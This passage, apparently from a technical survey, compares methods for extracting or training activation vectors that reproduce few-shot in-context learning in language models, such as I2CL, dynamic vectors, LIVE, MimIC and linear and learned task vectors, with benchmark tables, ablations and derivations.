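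I2CL can therefore be seen as a very restricted kind of fine-tuning. On the same nine datasets, it averaged 75.1% with 128 trained numbers, while LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, averaged 73.2% with about 4.2 million. Training few numbers may be an advantage with so little data.

### Benchmark results

In the 2024 comparison on Llama 2 7B, ordinary in-context learning averaged 76.4%, just above I2CL. The last-token task vector scored 66.2% and the in-context vector 64.4%. However, using the in-context vector here required treating each input as the unwanted text and its label as the wanted text, which is far from the method's intended use.

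By these averages, I2CL recovers 93% of the few-shot gain, but the share falls to 80% without the Subj dataset. Demonstrations barely help on Subj, where I2CL scores 73.8% and in-context learning 52.6%. I2CL falls furthest short of in-context learning on a dataset of emotions in dialogue, where it scores 63.7% and in-context learning 75.5%.

I2CL also roughly matched in-context learning on GPT-J, where both averaged about 68%, and on Llama 3 8B, where both averaged about 72%. (The published averages for Llama 3 are around 81% because they divide the sum over nine datasets by eight.) Combining I2CL with demonstrations worked better than either alone, averaging 82.0% on eight datasets with Llama 2, compared with 75.2% for demonstrations and 73.8% for I2CL.

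The ablations on Llama 2 7B change one design choice at a time:

| Variant of I2CL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.1% |
| Attention outputs only | 67.0% |
| MLP outputs only | 70.3% |
| Hidden states instead of attention and MLP outputs | 56.8% |
| Early third of the layers only | 58.2% |
| Middle third only | 64.1% |
| Late third only | 64.0% |
| Injection at the last token only | 66.8% |
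| Addition only, with positive λ and β fixed at 1 | 63.6% |
| No noise during calibration | 72.2% |
| Ten times as much noise | 40.5% |

Some of these variants remove trained coefficients as well as activations. Using a third of the layers leaves a third of the coefficients, and fixing β at 1 removes half of them. The results therefore can't show how much task information each layer or module contains. But they suggest that being able to weaken or subtract activations is useful, and the calibrated coefficients are negative at some layers.

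### Does the order of demonstrations matter?

In-context learning can depend heavily on the order of the demonstrations. I2CL's averages are unaffected by order because the model processes each demonstration separately and a mean is the same in any order. A state vector can change with the order, since the activations at each arrow token depend on all the tokens before it.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested sensitivity to the choice and order of demonstrations by drawing 20 random sets and keeping the one with the worst in-context learning accuracy on held-out data. With this set, in-context learning lost about 7 points and I2CL about 0.5, so demonstrations that work badly in a prompt can still work well in I2CL. But they selected the worst set for in-context learning, and other sets may work badly for I2CL.

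I2CL is insensitive to the order of its demonstrations, but the main results suggest that it is sensitive to which examples it receives. Over five random draws of demonstrations, its standard deviation averages 3.0 points across the nine datasets, compared with 2.6 for in-context learning.

### Rotating the query and selecting slices

*Beyond Demonstrations* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic vectors, which address the same problems. The paper does not cite or test state vectors or I2CL, so dynamic vectors are a parallel development. The method is closer to the joint search of Hojel and colleagues.

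Given four antonym pairs, the method builds four prompts. Each prompt uses a different pair as the query, without its output, and the other three as demonstrations. The method then averages each layer's combined attention output at the last token across the four prompts. Like inner optimization, this reduces the influence of any one query, but here every query follows the same number of demonstrations. This requires one run per example instead of a single run.

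The method then cuts each layer's average into equal slices of neighbouring coordinates and searches for the best set of slices to inject. The search again uses REINFORCE. Every slice starts with a 50% chance of inclusion, and the target is the correct outputs of the same examples. For Llama 2 7B with 32 slices per layer, the method chooses among 1,024 slices using as few as four labelled examples. It also uses the training loss to choose between addition and replacement, and to choose the strength from a small set of values.

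Cai and colleagues tested three 7B models on six classification datasets:

| Labelled examples | In-context learning | LoRA | Dynamic vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 56.1% | 46.3% | 60.9% |
| 16 | 65.0% | 52.7% | 65.1% |

With eight examples, about four fifths of the dynamic vector's advantage over in-context learning comes from one dataset, sarcastic headline detection. In-context learning scores only 24% to 35% on this two-label task, and the dynamic vector scores 49% to 54%, which is about chance. On the other five datasets, the dynamic vector leads by about one point.

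Among the vector methods, multimodal task vectors, which average head outputs and inject them at selected positions, came closest to dynamic vectors in accuracy. With eight examples on Llama 2 7B, they averaged 58.3%, compared with 60.5% for dynamic vectors. The last-token task vector scored only 22.5%, far below chance on the two-label tasks, even though Cai and colleagues picked its layer by test accuracy. Many of its outputs were probably not valid labels, so this score is a poor measure of how it compares with dynamic vectors.

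Rotating the query raised the dynamic vector's average accuracy on Llama 2 from 55.7% with a single prompt to 60.5%, although accuracy fell on two of the six datasets. Averaging over 50 randomly shuffled prompts gave 48.8%, and averaging over 100 gave 42.6%. Cai and colleagues found that the model increasingly gave the same label for every input, and suggest that too many prompts dilute the task signal. The drop is surprising because averaging more prompts should normally make the mean more stable.

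Smaller slices gave higher accuracy. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on three datasets was 53% with one slice per layer, 65% with as many slices as attention heads and 66% with twice as many. As with the I2CL ablations, part of this gain may come from training, because more slices give the search more options to fit to the labels.

Dynamic vectors also do well on most simple word tasks. With eight examples, Llama 2 matches its few-shot accuracy on capitalization, capitals, past tense and plurals. On antonyms, it scores 49.8% with the vector and 69.1% with demonstrations.

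## What is gained by fitting the vector instead of reading it off?

The estimators so far start from activations that the model computes from text, although some then adjust them by training. It is also possible to fit a vector, by gradient descent or regression, so that it has the wanted effect when injected. What we can learn from such a vector depends on the target it is fitted to. Suppose the demonstrations show antonyms, but the model wrongly completes "fast →" with "quick". A vector fitted to the model's few-shot behaviour should also produce "quick", while one fitted to the correct answers should produce "slow".

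Fitting a vector to few-shot behaviour doesn't require correct answers for the training queries, because the targets are the model's own few-shot outputs. However, the resulting vector is unlikely to be much more accurate than prompting with the demonstrations. Fitting to correct answers removes that limit, but it requires labelled data and makes it less clear whether the vector reflects anything the model inferred from a prompt.

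### Imitating the few-shot output

The learnable in-context vector (LIVE) has to cope with a single task that mixes questions as different as "What is this?" and "How many are there?". Peng and colleagues multiply each layer's vector $v_\ell$ by its weight $\alpha_\ell$ and add the result to the layer's output at the query's tokens:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha_\ell v_\ell$$

For IDEFICS-9B, the model in their experiments, this means training 131,104 numbers. A training step works as follows:

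1. Take one question from the training set, and draw 32 other examples at random as demonstrations.
2. Run the model on the question with the demonstrations, and record the probabilities it gives to possible answers.
3. Run it on the question alone, with the vectors added.
4. Adjust the vectors and weights so that the second set of probabilities moves closer to the first, and the correct answer becomes more probable.

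The loss has one term for each of the two aims in the last step:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{few-shot}} \,\|\, P_{\text{LIVE}}\big) - \lambda \log P_{\text{LIVE}}(\text{correct answer})$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when LIVE gives little probability to answers that are likely with demonstrations. Since the 32 demonstrations change at every step, fixed vectors can't reproduce the effect of any particular set. They can only capture what different sets have in common, so training replaces the averaging used in most extraction methods.

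These are the accuracies on two datasets after training on 8,000 question-answer pairs from each. OK-VQA has questions that require outside knowledge:

| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 29.3% | 30.5% |
| Function vector | 30.2% | 31.0% |
| In-context vector | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Last-token task vector | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| LoRA | 49.0% | 34.2% |
| LIVE | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| 32 demonstrations | 56.2% | 48.5% |

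The last-token task vector recovers 54% of the few-shot gain on VQAv2 and 12% on OK-VQA. LIVE recovers about 109% on both, using about 1/25 of the computation that 32 demonstrations require.

Some of the extracted vectors' errors are in the form of the answer. With the in-context vector, IDEFICS gave about 2,600 meaningless answers on VQAv2, such as a bare line break, compared with about 260 zero-shot. The last-token task vector produced no meaningless answers, but it led the model to answer "yes" or "no" to 111 questions that called for something else. These errors affect about 1% of the 10,000 test questions, so they explain very little of the 15-point gap between this vector and LIVE.

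Peng and colleagues also trained LIVE with each part of the loss alone. Training it to imitate the few-shot output, without correct answers, gave 54.8% on VQAv2 and 46.9% on OK-VQA, which is 95% and 91% of the few-shot gain. Training on correct answers alone gave 41.6% and 44.0%. The few-shot output probably provides more information per question because it includes a probability for every possible answer, while a label only identifies one. But LIVE beats the demonstrations only when it also trains on the labels, and it then has the benefit of 8,000 labelled pairs, compared with 32 in each few-shot prompt.

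The comparison with LoRA is less informative than it looks because Peng and colleagues applied LoRA only to the part of the model that turns the last hidden state into token scores, to keep the number of trained parameters similar. People normally apply it to attention layers throughout the model.

### A vector for every attention head

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, corrected this comparison and proposed a successor to LIVE called MimIC. Several of them had also worked on LIVE. They start from the way demonstrations enter an attention head. For one token of the query, the head's output with demonstrations is exactly

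$$a = a_{\text{query}} + \mu\,(a_{\text{demos}} - a_{\text{query}})$$

Here $a_{\text{query}}$ is what the head would output if the token attended only to the query, $a_{\text{demos}}$ is the output if it attended only to the demonstrations, and $\mu$ is the fraction of its attention that goes to the demonstrations. The same demonstrations can move tokens by different amounts because $\mu$ can differ between tokens. For example, if $a_{\text{query}} = 2$ and $a_{\text{demos}} = 6$, a token with $\mu = 0.25$ gets 3 and a token with $\mu = 0.75$ gets 5.

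LIVE doesn't allow for this, because $\alpha_\ell$ is the same for every query. It also adds its vectors after the MLP, where the heads' outputs are already mixed. MimIC gives each head its own vector and uses a small trained layer to compute the strength from the query token. This is still an approximation, because the direction of $a_{\text{demos}} - a_{\text{query}}$ also depends on the token, while MimIC's vector for each head has a fixed direction.

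MimIC also changes the loss. It keeps the term for correct answers but replaces the divergence with the squared distance between the hidden states with and without demonstrations, averaged over all layers. This new term penalizes departures from the few-shot run throughout the model, whereas LIVE's divergence constrains only the output.

Jiang and colleagues gave each trained method 1,000 examples and tested two models. Idefics is the model from the LIVE experiments, and Idefics2 is a newer one with 8 billion parameters:

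| Method | VQAv2, Idefics | OK-VQA, Idefics | VQAv2, Idefics2 | OK-VQA, Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 29.3% | 30.5% | 55.4% | 43.1% |
| Function vector | 30.2% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 34.6% |
| Last-token task vector | 43.7% | 32.7% | 47.1% | 38.3% |
| LIVE | 53.7% | 46.1% | 67.6% | 54.9% |
| LoRA | 55.6% | 47.1% | 66.5% | 55.1% |
| MimIC | 59.6% | 52.1% | 69.3% | 58.7% |
| Demonstrations (32 or 8) | 56.2% | 48.5% | 66.2% | 57.7% |

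When LoRA is applied to all the attention layers, LIVE's lead over it disappears on Idefics, and the two are about even on Idefics2. LoRA does better here with 1,000 examples than it did with 8,000 in the earlier test, so the earlier result mostly reflects where LoRA was applied. LIVE still captions images better on both models, and it trains far fewer parameters (0.13 million, compared with 25 million for LoRA on Idefics).

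MimIC leads throughout, but the query-dependent strength explains only part of its advantage. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the strength for each head, accuracy on Idefics fell from 59.6% to 58.0% on VQAv2 and from 52.1% to 50.9% on OK-VQA. MimIC beats LIVE by about 6 points on each dataset, so most of that lead must come from the other changes: separate vectors for each head, their position after attention, the new loss, and twice as many trained parameters.

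On Idefics2, the extracted vectors do worse than no vector. But the comparison leaves out the head-averaging method from *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024), which seems better suited to these models. Fitting could have a smaller lead over that method than over the single-layer vectors from 2023.

### Measuring how well a vector imitates demonstrations

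LIVE uses the KL divergence for training. Kwon and colleagues use it to evaluate any estimator, however it obtains its vector. Their measure, $d_{\text{NTP}}$, is the divergence between the next-token probabilities with demonstrations and with the vector, averaged over queries $x$:

$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{few-shot}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

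They compute it over the permitted labels only. It doesn't require knowing which label is correct.

Suppose that, with demonstrations, a model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive and a 10% chance of being negative. If the vector leads to 60% and 40%, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

If the vector produces probabilities of 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.55. Measured by accuracy, the first vector would be a perfect substitute for the demonstrations on this review and the second a complete failure, although their probabilities differ by only 20 points.

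Kwon and colleagues tested whether $d_{\text{NTP}}$ predicts accuracy for last-token task vectors, function vectors, state vectors and I2CL, using four classification datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They repeated each test with 20 random sets of 30 demonstrations. Lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than −0.6.

These correlations were calculated separately for each method, across the different sets of demonstrations. They therefore support using $d_{\text{NTP}}$ to choose among vectors from one estimator, but are weaker evidence that it can rank different estimators.

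The measure also uses the few-shot output as the ideal. If a vector corrects the few-shot output from "quick" to "slow", its accuracy rises, but so does its $d_{\text{NTP}}$. A low value therefore shows that the vector imitates the few-shot output well, which is only desirable if the demonstrations work well.

### Fitting the shift by regression

Minimizing $d_{\text{NTP}}$ directly would require gradient descent. Kwon and colleagues wanted a formula, so they minimize the squared error between hidden states at the final layer instead:

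$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert h_{\text{few-shot}} - h_{\text{zero-shot}} - v \rVert^2$$

They prove that a small squared error guarantees a small divergence:

$$d_{\text{NTP}} \le C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}}$$

The constant $C_1$ limits how much the model's output matrix can stretch a vector, and $C_2$ limits how fast log-probabilities can change with the token scores. If two hidden states are a distance $\delta$ apart, their token scores are at most $C_1\delta$ apart, and the log-probability of any label changes by at most $C_1 C_2 \delta$. The KL divergence is a weighted average of these changes, so it is also at most $C_1 C_2 \delta$. Averaging over queries gives the result, because the mean of $\delta$ is at most the square root of the mean of $\delta^2$.

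The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because a vector can have a large squared error and still imitate the demonstrations perfectly. On a two-label task, the choice between the labels depends on the difference between their scores, and therefore on a single direction in the hidden state. Errors in the other 4,095 directions of a Llama 3.1 8B state raise the squared error but don't affect the label probabilities.

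The linear task vector is $v = W h_{\text{zero-shot}}$. To find $W$, Kwon and colleagues take 256 queries without labels, run each one with and without the demonstrations, and record the two final-layer states. The zero-shot states form the columns of a matrix $H$, and the differences form the columns of $Y$. Ridge regression then minimizes

$$\lVert Y - WH \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

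and the solution is

$$W = Y H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Suppose that hidden states consist of a single number and that there are two queries. Their zero-shot states are 1 and 2, and the demonstrations shift them by 0.5 and 1. Without a penalty, the best $W$ is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{2.5}{5} = 0.5$$

which predicts both shifts exactly. With a penalty of λ = 5, it is

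$$\frac{2.5}{5 + 5} = 0.25$$

and the predicted shifts, 0.25 and 0.5, are only half as large as they should be.

The penalty looks harmful in the example because two queries are enough to determine one number. For Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ has nearly 17 million entries, while 256 queries provide only about a million numbers to fit. Infinitely many matrices would fit them perfectly, and most would do badly on new queries, so the penalty favours a matrix with small entries. Kwon and colleagues use λ = 5, but average accuracy was 75.2% with penalties of 1, 5 and 10, so the exact value hardly matters. Real hidden states presumably have large enough norms that a penalty of this size shrinks the shifts much less than in the example.

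The same solution can also be written as

$$v = Y (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top h_{\text{zero-shot}}$$

which shows that the vector for a new query is a weighted sum of the 256 measured shifts. The weights depend on how the new query's state relates to the earlier ones. In the one-number example with the penalty, a new query with state 2 gets weights of 0.2 and 0.4, so its shift is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5. This explains how the method can treat positive and negative reviews differently without ever seeing their labels. If their zero-shot states differ, they get different mixtures of shifts.

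### Does the shift have to depend on the query?

Kwon and colleagues tested this by replacing the matrix with one constant vector, the mean of the measured shifts. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over eight datasets fell from 75.2% to 55.7%, below the zero-shot score of 63.5%. They conclude that a query-dependent shift is essential.

That conclusion probably holds only for the final layer. After that layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by its output matrix, so a constant vector adds the same amount to a label's score for every query. Suppose the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is 1 for a positive review and 3 for a negative one. A constant vector shifts both differences by the same amount, so the positive review's difference stays 2 below the negative review's, and the model can't classify both correctly.

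When a constant vector is added in the middle of the model, the remaining layers can combine it with the query, which is how one function vector can produce a different antonym for each word. The linear task vector has to depend on the query because it acts so late in the model.

More flexible mappings can be more accurate. A two-layer neural network that computes the shift from the zero-shot state scored 77.7%, and a 16-layer one scored 79.4% but took 5.5 times as long to fit. LoRA, which Kwon and colleagues trained to minimize the same squared error, was less accurate than the linear task vector with 10 demonstrations. With 30 or 50, it was more accurate but took about three times as long. The linear version's main advantages are therefore that it is fast and has a formula, although it also had the highest average accuracy in their main comparison with extracted vectors.

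Fitting also lets one model imitate another. Kwon and colleagues fitted task vectors for Qwen 2.5 7B to the few-shot behaviour of the 72B version. The two models have hidden states of different sizes but share a vocabulary, so the regression predicts changes in token scores instead of changes in hidden states. The smaller model averaged 73.6% with its own task vectors and 80.0% with the transferred ones, which matched the larger model's score with linear task vectors.

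The exception was TREC, a dataset of question types, where the smaller model fell from 84.3% to 71.2%. On TREC the larger model was worse at using demonstrations than the smaller one (75.4% versus 87.0%), so the smaller model seems to have copied this weakness.

### Training on correct answers

The learned task vector of Yang and colleagues makes no use of few-shot behaviour. For a query $x$ with correct answer $y$, training minimizes

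$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta, \mathbb{L}, \mathbb{P})$$

where θ is the vector, $\mathbb{L}$ is the set of layers to inject it at, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the set of token positions. If there are several layers or positions, each combination gets its own vector. With one layer and one position, training adjusts only 4,096 numbers on Llama 3.1 8B.

The training sets are small by the standards of fine-tuning. For antonyms, Yang and colleagues train on 240 examples and use 160 to decide when to stop. Training runs for at most ten rounds of 100 examples each, and ends early if accuracy on the 160 fails to improve for two rounds in a row.

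They tested the method on seven tasks. Three involve single words (capitals, antonyms and capitalization). The others are SST-2, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews, TREC, and two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, SNLI and RTE. These are the average accuracies on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Where the vector goes | Last-token task vector | Function vector | Learned task vector |
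|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, last token | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
| Layer 16, fourth token | 2.16% | 2.68% | 78.39% |
| Layer 16, last five tokens | 17.97% | 31.88% | 86.43% |
| Every fourth layer, last token | 19.18% | 6.05% | 82.44% |
| Every fourth layer, last five tokens | 18.15% | 0.38% | 51.39% |
| Layer 16, last token, with eight demonstrations in the prompt | 56.12% | 74.78% | 84.61% |

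A single learned vector in the middle of the model does better than eight demonstrations alone, which give slightly under 80%. It also works at the fourth token, where the extracted vectors are useless. Training can find a vector suited to any position, whereas extraction is limited to what the model stores at that position.

The 46-point lead in the first row would probably be smaller against well-placed extracted vectors, because layer 16 is just the middle of the model, not a layer tuned for them. The lead is still real, since Yang and colleagues found the learned vector ahead at every layer they tried. Most of the other rows also use the extracted vectors in ways they weren't designed for.

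More vectors don't always help. The learned method drops to 51.39% with vectors at five tokens in every fourth layer. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the three word tasks, and suspect that so many vectors overfit such simple tasks.

The method also works for longer answers. Yang and colleagues used questions with one short-sighted and one far-sighted option, and had a language model rate how strongly each written response favoured the short-sighted option. Responses generated with the learned vector got higher ratings than those generated with either extracted vector or with demonstrations.

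LIVE did badly when trained only on correct answers, but here they are enough. One likely reason is that questions about images have very many possible answers, while four of the seven tasks here have only a few labels. The two experiments also use different models and training procedures, so they don't show which target is better in general.

### Transfer and composition

Yang and colleagues tested whether a learned vector works outside the task it was trained on. When they applied the SNLI vector to the other six tasks, it scored 46.21% on RTE and between 0% and 1.3% on the rest. SNLI and RTE have the same two labels, "true" and "false", and the researchers conclude that vectors transfer only between tasks whose labels overlap. A vector trained on capitals, which shares no answers with the other tasks, didn't transfer to any of them.

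The transfer to RTE is weaker than 46% might suggest, because guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. The other scores are near zero because the model can answer with any word, so a vector that leads it to the wrong labels gets nothing right. The SNLI vector clearly gets the model to answer "true" or "false" on RTE, but there is no sign that it helps the model judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is the skill the two tasks share.

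In the composition test, Yang and colleagues trained one vector to translate English into French ("dog" to "chien") and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones ("actor" to "actress"). They then used the sum of the two vectors for a task that neither had been trained on, turning an English masculine noun into a French feminine one ("actor" to "actrice"). The sum was substantially more accurate than either zero-shot prompts or demonstrations of the combined task. A vector that only brought up a fixed list of answers would have trouble doing this, since the right answer depends on the noun.

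### Does a trained vector show what the model inferred?

One objection to fitting the vector is that training it on labels makes it a very small fine-tuning method, which is how Yang and colleagues promote it. They compared it with two established methods on SST-2, limiting all three to the first layer. The learned vector scored 92.89%. LoRA scored 91.63% with twice as many trained parameters, and prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs for the attention heads, scored 85.67% with the same number as the vector. Nobody takes a LoRA adapter trained on antonyms as evidence of what a model infers from "hot → cold, big → small", and it isn't clear why a vector should be different merely because it is added to a hidden state.

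The high accuracy strengthens this objection. Adding the learned vector to a prompt with eight demonstrations raises accuracy from just under 80% to 84.61%, so the vector must contribute something the model did not get from the prompt. If the vector were the model's own summary of the demonstrations, it shouldn't do better than the demonstrations, and adding it to a prompt that already contains them should change little.

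Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each of the seven tasks and measured the cosine similarity between them. Vectors for the same task were similar, so separate training runs find related solutions. Vectors for different tasks mostly were not, except that those for SNLI and RTE were moderately similar. Like the transfer result, this exception suggests that a vector's direction depends heavily on the words it has to make more likely. Five runs could therefore produce similar vectors even if those vectors had nothing to do with in-context learning.

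They also followed the hidden states through the layers on SST-2 and found that the learned vector moves them towards the path they take with demonstrations. They measured how often the state already pointed to the correct label, how far the correct label was ahead of the wrong one, and how closely the state aligned with the label words in general. But any vector that makes the model answer correctly has to improve these measures by the last layer, whether or not it has a similar effect to demonstrations.

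LIVE makes a better case, because Peng and colleagues compared its effect with the effect of demonstrations directly. They measured how 32 demonstrations shift the hidden state of the first answer token, and how each vector shifts the same state. These are the cosine similarities between the two shifts:

| Vector | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | −0.106 | 0.218 |
| In-context vector | 0.027 | −0.190 |
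| Last-token task vector | 0.486 | 0.326 |
| LIVE | 0.742 | 0.829 |

By this measure, the trained vector comes closer to the effect of demonstrations than the vectors extracted from them do. This is partly by design, since LIVE is trained to give the same answers as the few-shot run. But the loss doesn't include hidden states, so the similarity isn't guaranteed.

A trained vector can succeed without reproducing the hidden states of the few-shot run. Jiang and colleagues measured how far each method's hidden states are from those with 32 demonstrations, averaged over layers. On VQAv2, the distance is 42.97 for zero-shot prompts, 33.79 for LIVE and 30.17 for MimIC. MimIC is more accurate than prompting with the demonstrations, and its loss penalizes this kind of distance, yet about 70% of the zero-shot distance remains. Some of that is probably unavoidable, because two different sets of demonstrations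 would also produce different hidden states.

The objection is weaker against one half of Hendel and colleagues' proposal, that later layers apply a vector θ to the query. A learned vector shows that the later layers can carry out the task when given one suitable vector. The model's weights are frozen, so knowledge such as the capital of France must already be in them. A learned vector is no evidence for the other half, that early layers compress demonstrations into θ, because its training involves no demonstrations.

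Yang and colleagues used learned vectors to study how the later layers apply θ. They passed θ through the $W_O W_V$ matrices of every attention head after the injection layer, added up the results, and scaled the sum to the length of θ. Injecting this sum in place of θ, and adding θ itself back only at the final layer, restored much of the accuracy gain. The same procedure with MLPs restored much less. Disabling the 10% of later heads that mattered most for the correct answer also hurt performance far more than disabling a random 10%. Attention heads therefore seem to be mainly responsible for applying a learned vector, although the model might use different heads when given real demonstrations.

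Comparing errors would better test what the vector has in common with demonstrations. If a model wrongly answers "quick" to an antonym query when given demonstrations, and makes the same mistake with a vector trained on correct antonyms, the training labels can't easily explain the agreement because they never contained that mistake. The model might still have made it without either, so the useful queries are those where adding demonstrations changes a right answer to a wrong one, or one wrong answer to another.

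## How much does the choice of layer matter?

Gradient descent can fit a vector to almost any layer, but an extracted vector's accuracy depends on the layer researchers read it from and on the number and position of the layers they inject it into.

Many experiments change the extraction layer and the injection layer at once. Hendel and colleagues read the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L and inject it after the same layer. If accuracy is low at some L, the state may not contain the task yet, or too few layers may remain to apply it. Function vectors are easier to interpret because each is a fixed sum of head outputs, so moving it to another layer changes only the injection layer.

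### Where accuracy peaks

In all seven models that Hendel and colleagues tested, accuracy rises to a peak at an intermediate layer and then falls. The peak comes at a similar layer in each model, so it is relatively earlier in deeper models. A peak at layer 15, for example, would be almost halfway up LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, but only a quarter of the way up LLaMA 30B, which has 60.

Todd and colleagues instead scale the injection layer with the model's depth. They add function vectors about a third of the way up, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The two groups' results don't contradict each other because they used different vectors, though a fixed layer number and a fixed fraction of the depth can't both be right for very deep models.

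When Todd and colleagues tried other layers, function vectors worked best in the early and middle ones. Accuracy then dropped sharply to almost zero, at around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The largest models had the strongest effects and the sharpest drop. The layer mattered less when the answer was already in the prompt, as when the model had to pick the one fruit from a list of animals. On such tasks, GPT-J's accuracy changed fairly little from layer to layer.

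Whole hidden states seem to need a later layer than function vectors. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 3,096 tasks, each with 30 input-output pairs derived from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Performance peaked around the 15th of 32 layers. State vectors peaked at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. In GPT-J, the average last-token state did much better at layer 15 of 28 than at layer 9.

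The difference probably comes from where each vector is read. The hidden state at the arrow token accumulates task information from attention heads layer by layer, so a state read at layer 9 excludes what later heads add. A function vector can include the outputs of heads above its injection layer (one of the ten heads used for GPT-J is in layer 24). It can therefore be injected earlier, which leaves more layers to apply it.

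Tikhonov and colleagues tested so many tasks that the peak in the middle layers is unlikely to be an artifact of using only a dozen word tasks. But they report it for a single model, and individual tasks may peak at different layers even though average performance peaks in the middle.

### Injecting at several layers

Adding a vector at more layers also makes the injection stronger. If we add $v$ after layers 10, 11 and 12, the residual stream contains about $3v$ after layer 12, unless the layers in between cancel some of it.

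This makes an experiment by Brumley and colleagues harder to interpret. They added in-context vectors and function vectors at one, two or four middle layers, and function vectors at all layers as well. In-context vectors had a weaker effect at fewer layers, but this may have little to do with which layers the researchers left out. These vectors are usually added at every layer, so using one layer of a 32-layer model makes only 1/32 of the usual additions. Brumley and colleagues don't report raising the strength to compensate.

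One study normally added function vectors at layer 11 of 32, about a third of the way through the model. On word tasks such as antonyms and capitals, all other placements lowered accuracy, and using several layers lowered it considerably. This supports the one-third rule for such tasks, although the datasets came from Todd and colleagues, who had proposed the rule.

On the two behavioural tasks, detoxification and positive sentiment, moving the function vector to a later middle layer raised average performance by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers raised it by up to 21.36%. Brumley and colleagues suggest that broad behaviours may depend on later layers than word tasks do. The first gain fits this explanation because the strength stayed the same, but the second could come partly from doubling the strength.

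At layer 11, where they were first applied, the function vectors reduced the share of outputs with positive sentiment from 23.8% to 15.4%. Some of the improvement from moving them to another layer may just come from avoiding this drop.

Brumley and colleagues found that text began to break down when they added function vectors at more than two layers, and became incoherent when they varied the vectors' strength directly. Haolin Yang and colleagues, who introduced learned task vectors, found that function vectors also became much less accurate when copied into every fourth layer. Learned vectors lost very little accuracy, because training can adjust each vector to the presence of the others.

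### Why does late injection fail for extracted vectors?

Todd and colleagues conclude from the late drop that function vectors trigger nonlinear computations in the middle of the model. Function vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers. If they simply pushed the hidden state towards the right word, they would work from any layer, including the last, because the residual stream would carry the push to the output. Todd and colleagues contrast function vectors with the word-arithmetic vectors that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had described, which work best in later layers and do little in early ones.

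One problem with late injection is that the vector's direction can favor words related to the task over the answer to the query. When Todd and colleagues decoded the antonym vector as if it were a final hidden state, the top words included "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong", which are related to opposition but are rarely the antonym of the query. Adding the vector just before the output would make these words more likely and do little to raise the probability of a correct answer such as "slow".

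A separate problem is that, near the output, the capitals vector favours the same cities whether the query is Russia or France. A constant shift at the final layer has the same problem.

Haolin Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On average over the seven tasks, vectors in early layers matched or beat eight demonstrations. Accuracy tended to fall with depth, but vectors in late layers still worked to some extent, and their lead over extracted vectors was largest there.

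Training solves the problem of direction. Learned vectors for late layers decode to words related to the task, while those for early layers decode to apparently random words. Training can't make a constant vector depend on the query, but some tasks don't require this. Suppose that a model gives these scores to possible answers just before the output:

| Review | "good" | "bad" | "positive" | "negative" |
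|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The model answers "good" or "bad", which both count as wrong because the labels are "positive" and "negative". The model has already classified the review, so a vector that adds 4 to both label scores is enough to make both answers correct.

No such constant works for antonyms, because the vector would have to favour "slow" after "fast" and "cold" after "hot". The four tasks with only a few possible labels may account for most of the accuracy in late layers, but the average over all seven tasks can't show whether they do.

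### How later layers transform the vector

A vector injected early has to pass through many layers before it affects the answer. If we add θ to the last token's state, a later attention head that attends to this token produces the extra output

$$c \, W_O W_V \, \theta$$

where $c$ is the weight the last token gives to itself. (This leaves out the rescaling before each layer.) As the previous section described, injecting the sum of $W_O W_V \theta$ over all later heads restores much of the accuracy gain.

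Haolin Yang and colleagues also found that many of the most important 10% of later heads come right after the injection layer, with a second group in the final layers. Randomly chosen heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, whereas the important ones attend more to the last few tokens. This makes sense, because a head with $c$ near zero can't pick up the vector directly. But the ranking uses each head's whole output, not just the part due to θ, so it may include heads that would matter for the answer without the vector.

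They then asked whether all the later layers together act on θ like a single matrix. With $h_L$ for the final-layer state without the vector and $h'_L$ for the state with it, the hypothesis is

$$h'_L - h_L \approx W \theta$$

with the same $W$ for every query. They tested this on SST-2, the dataset of film reviews:

1. Take the learned vector for one layer and add random noise to get many slightly different versions. A single version would leave most of $W$ undetermined.
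2. Inject the versions into sample prompts, and record how each one changes the final state.
3. Fit $W$ to these changes.
4. Use $W$ to construct a new vector, and test it in the real model.

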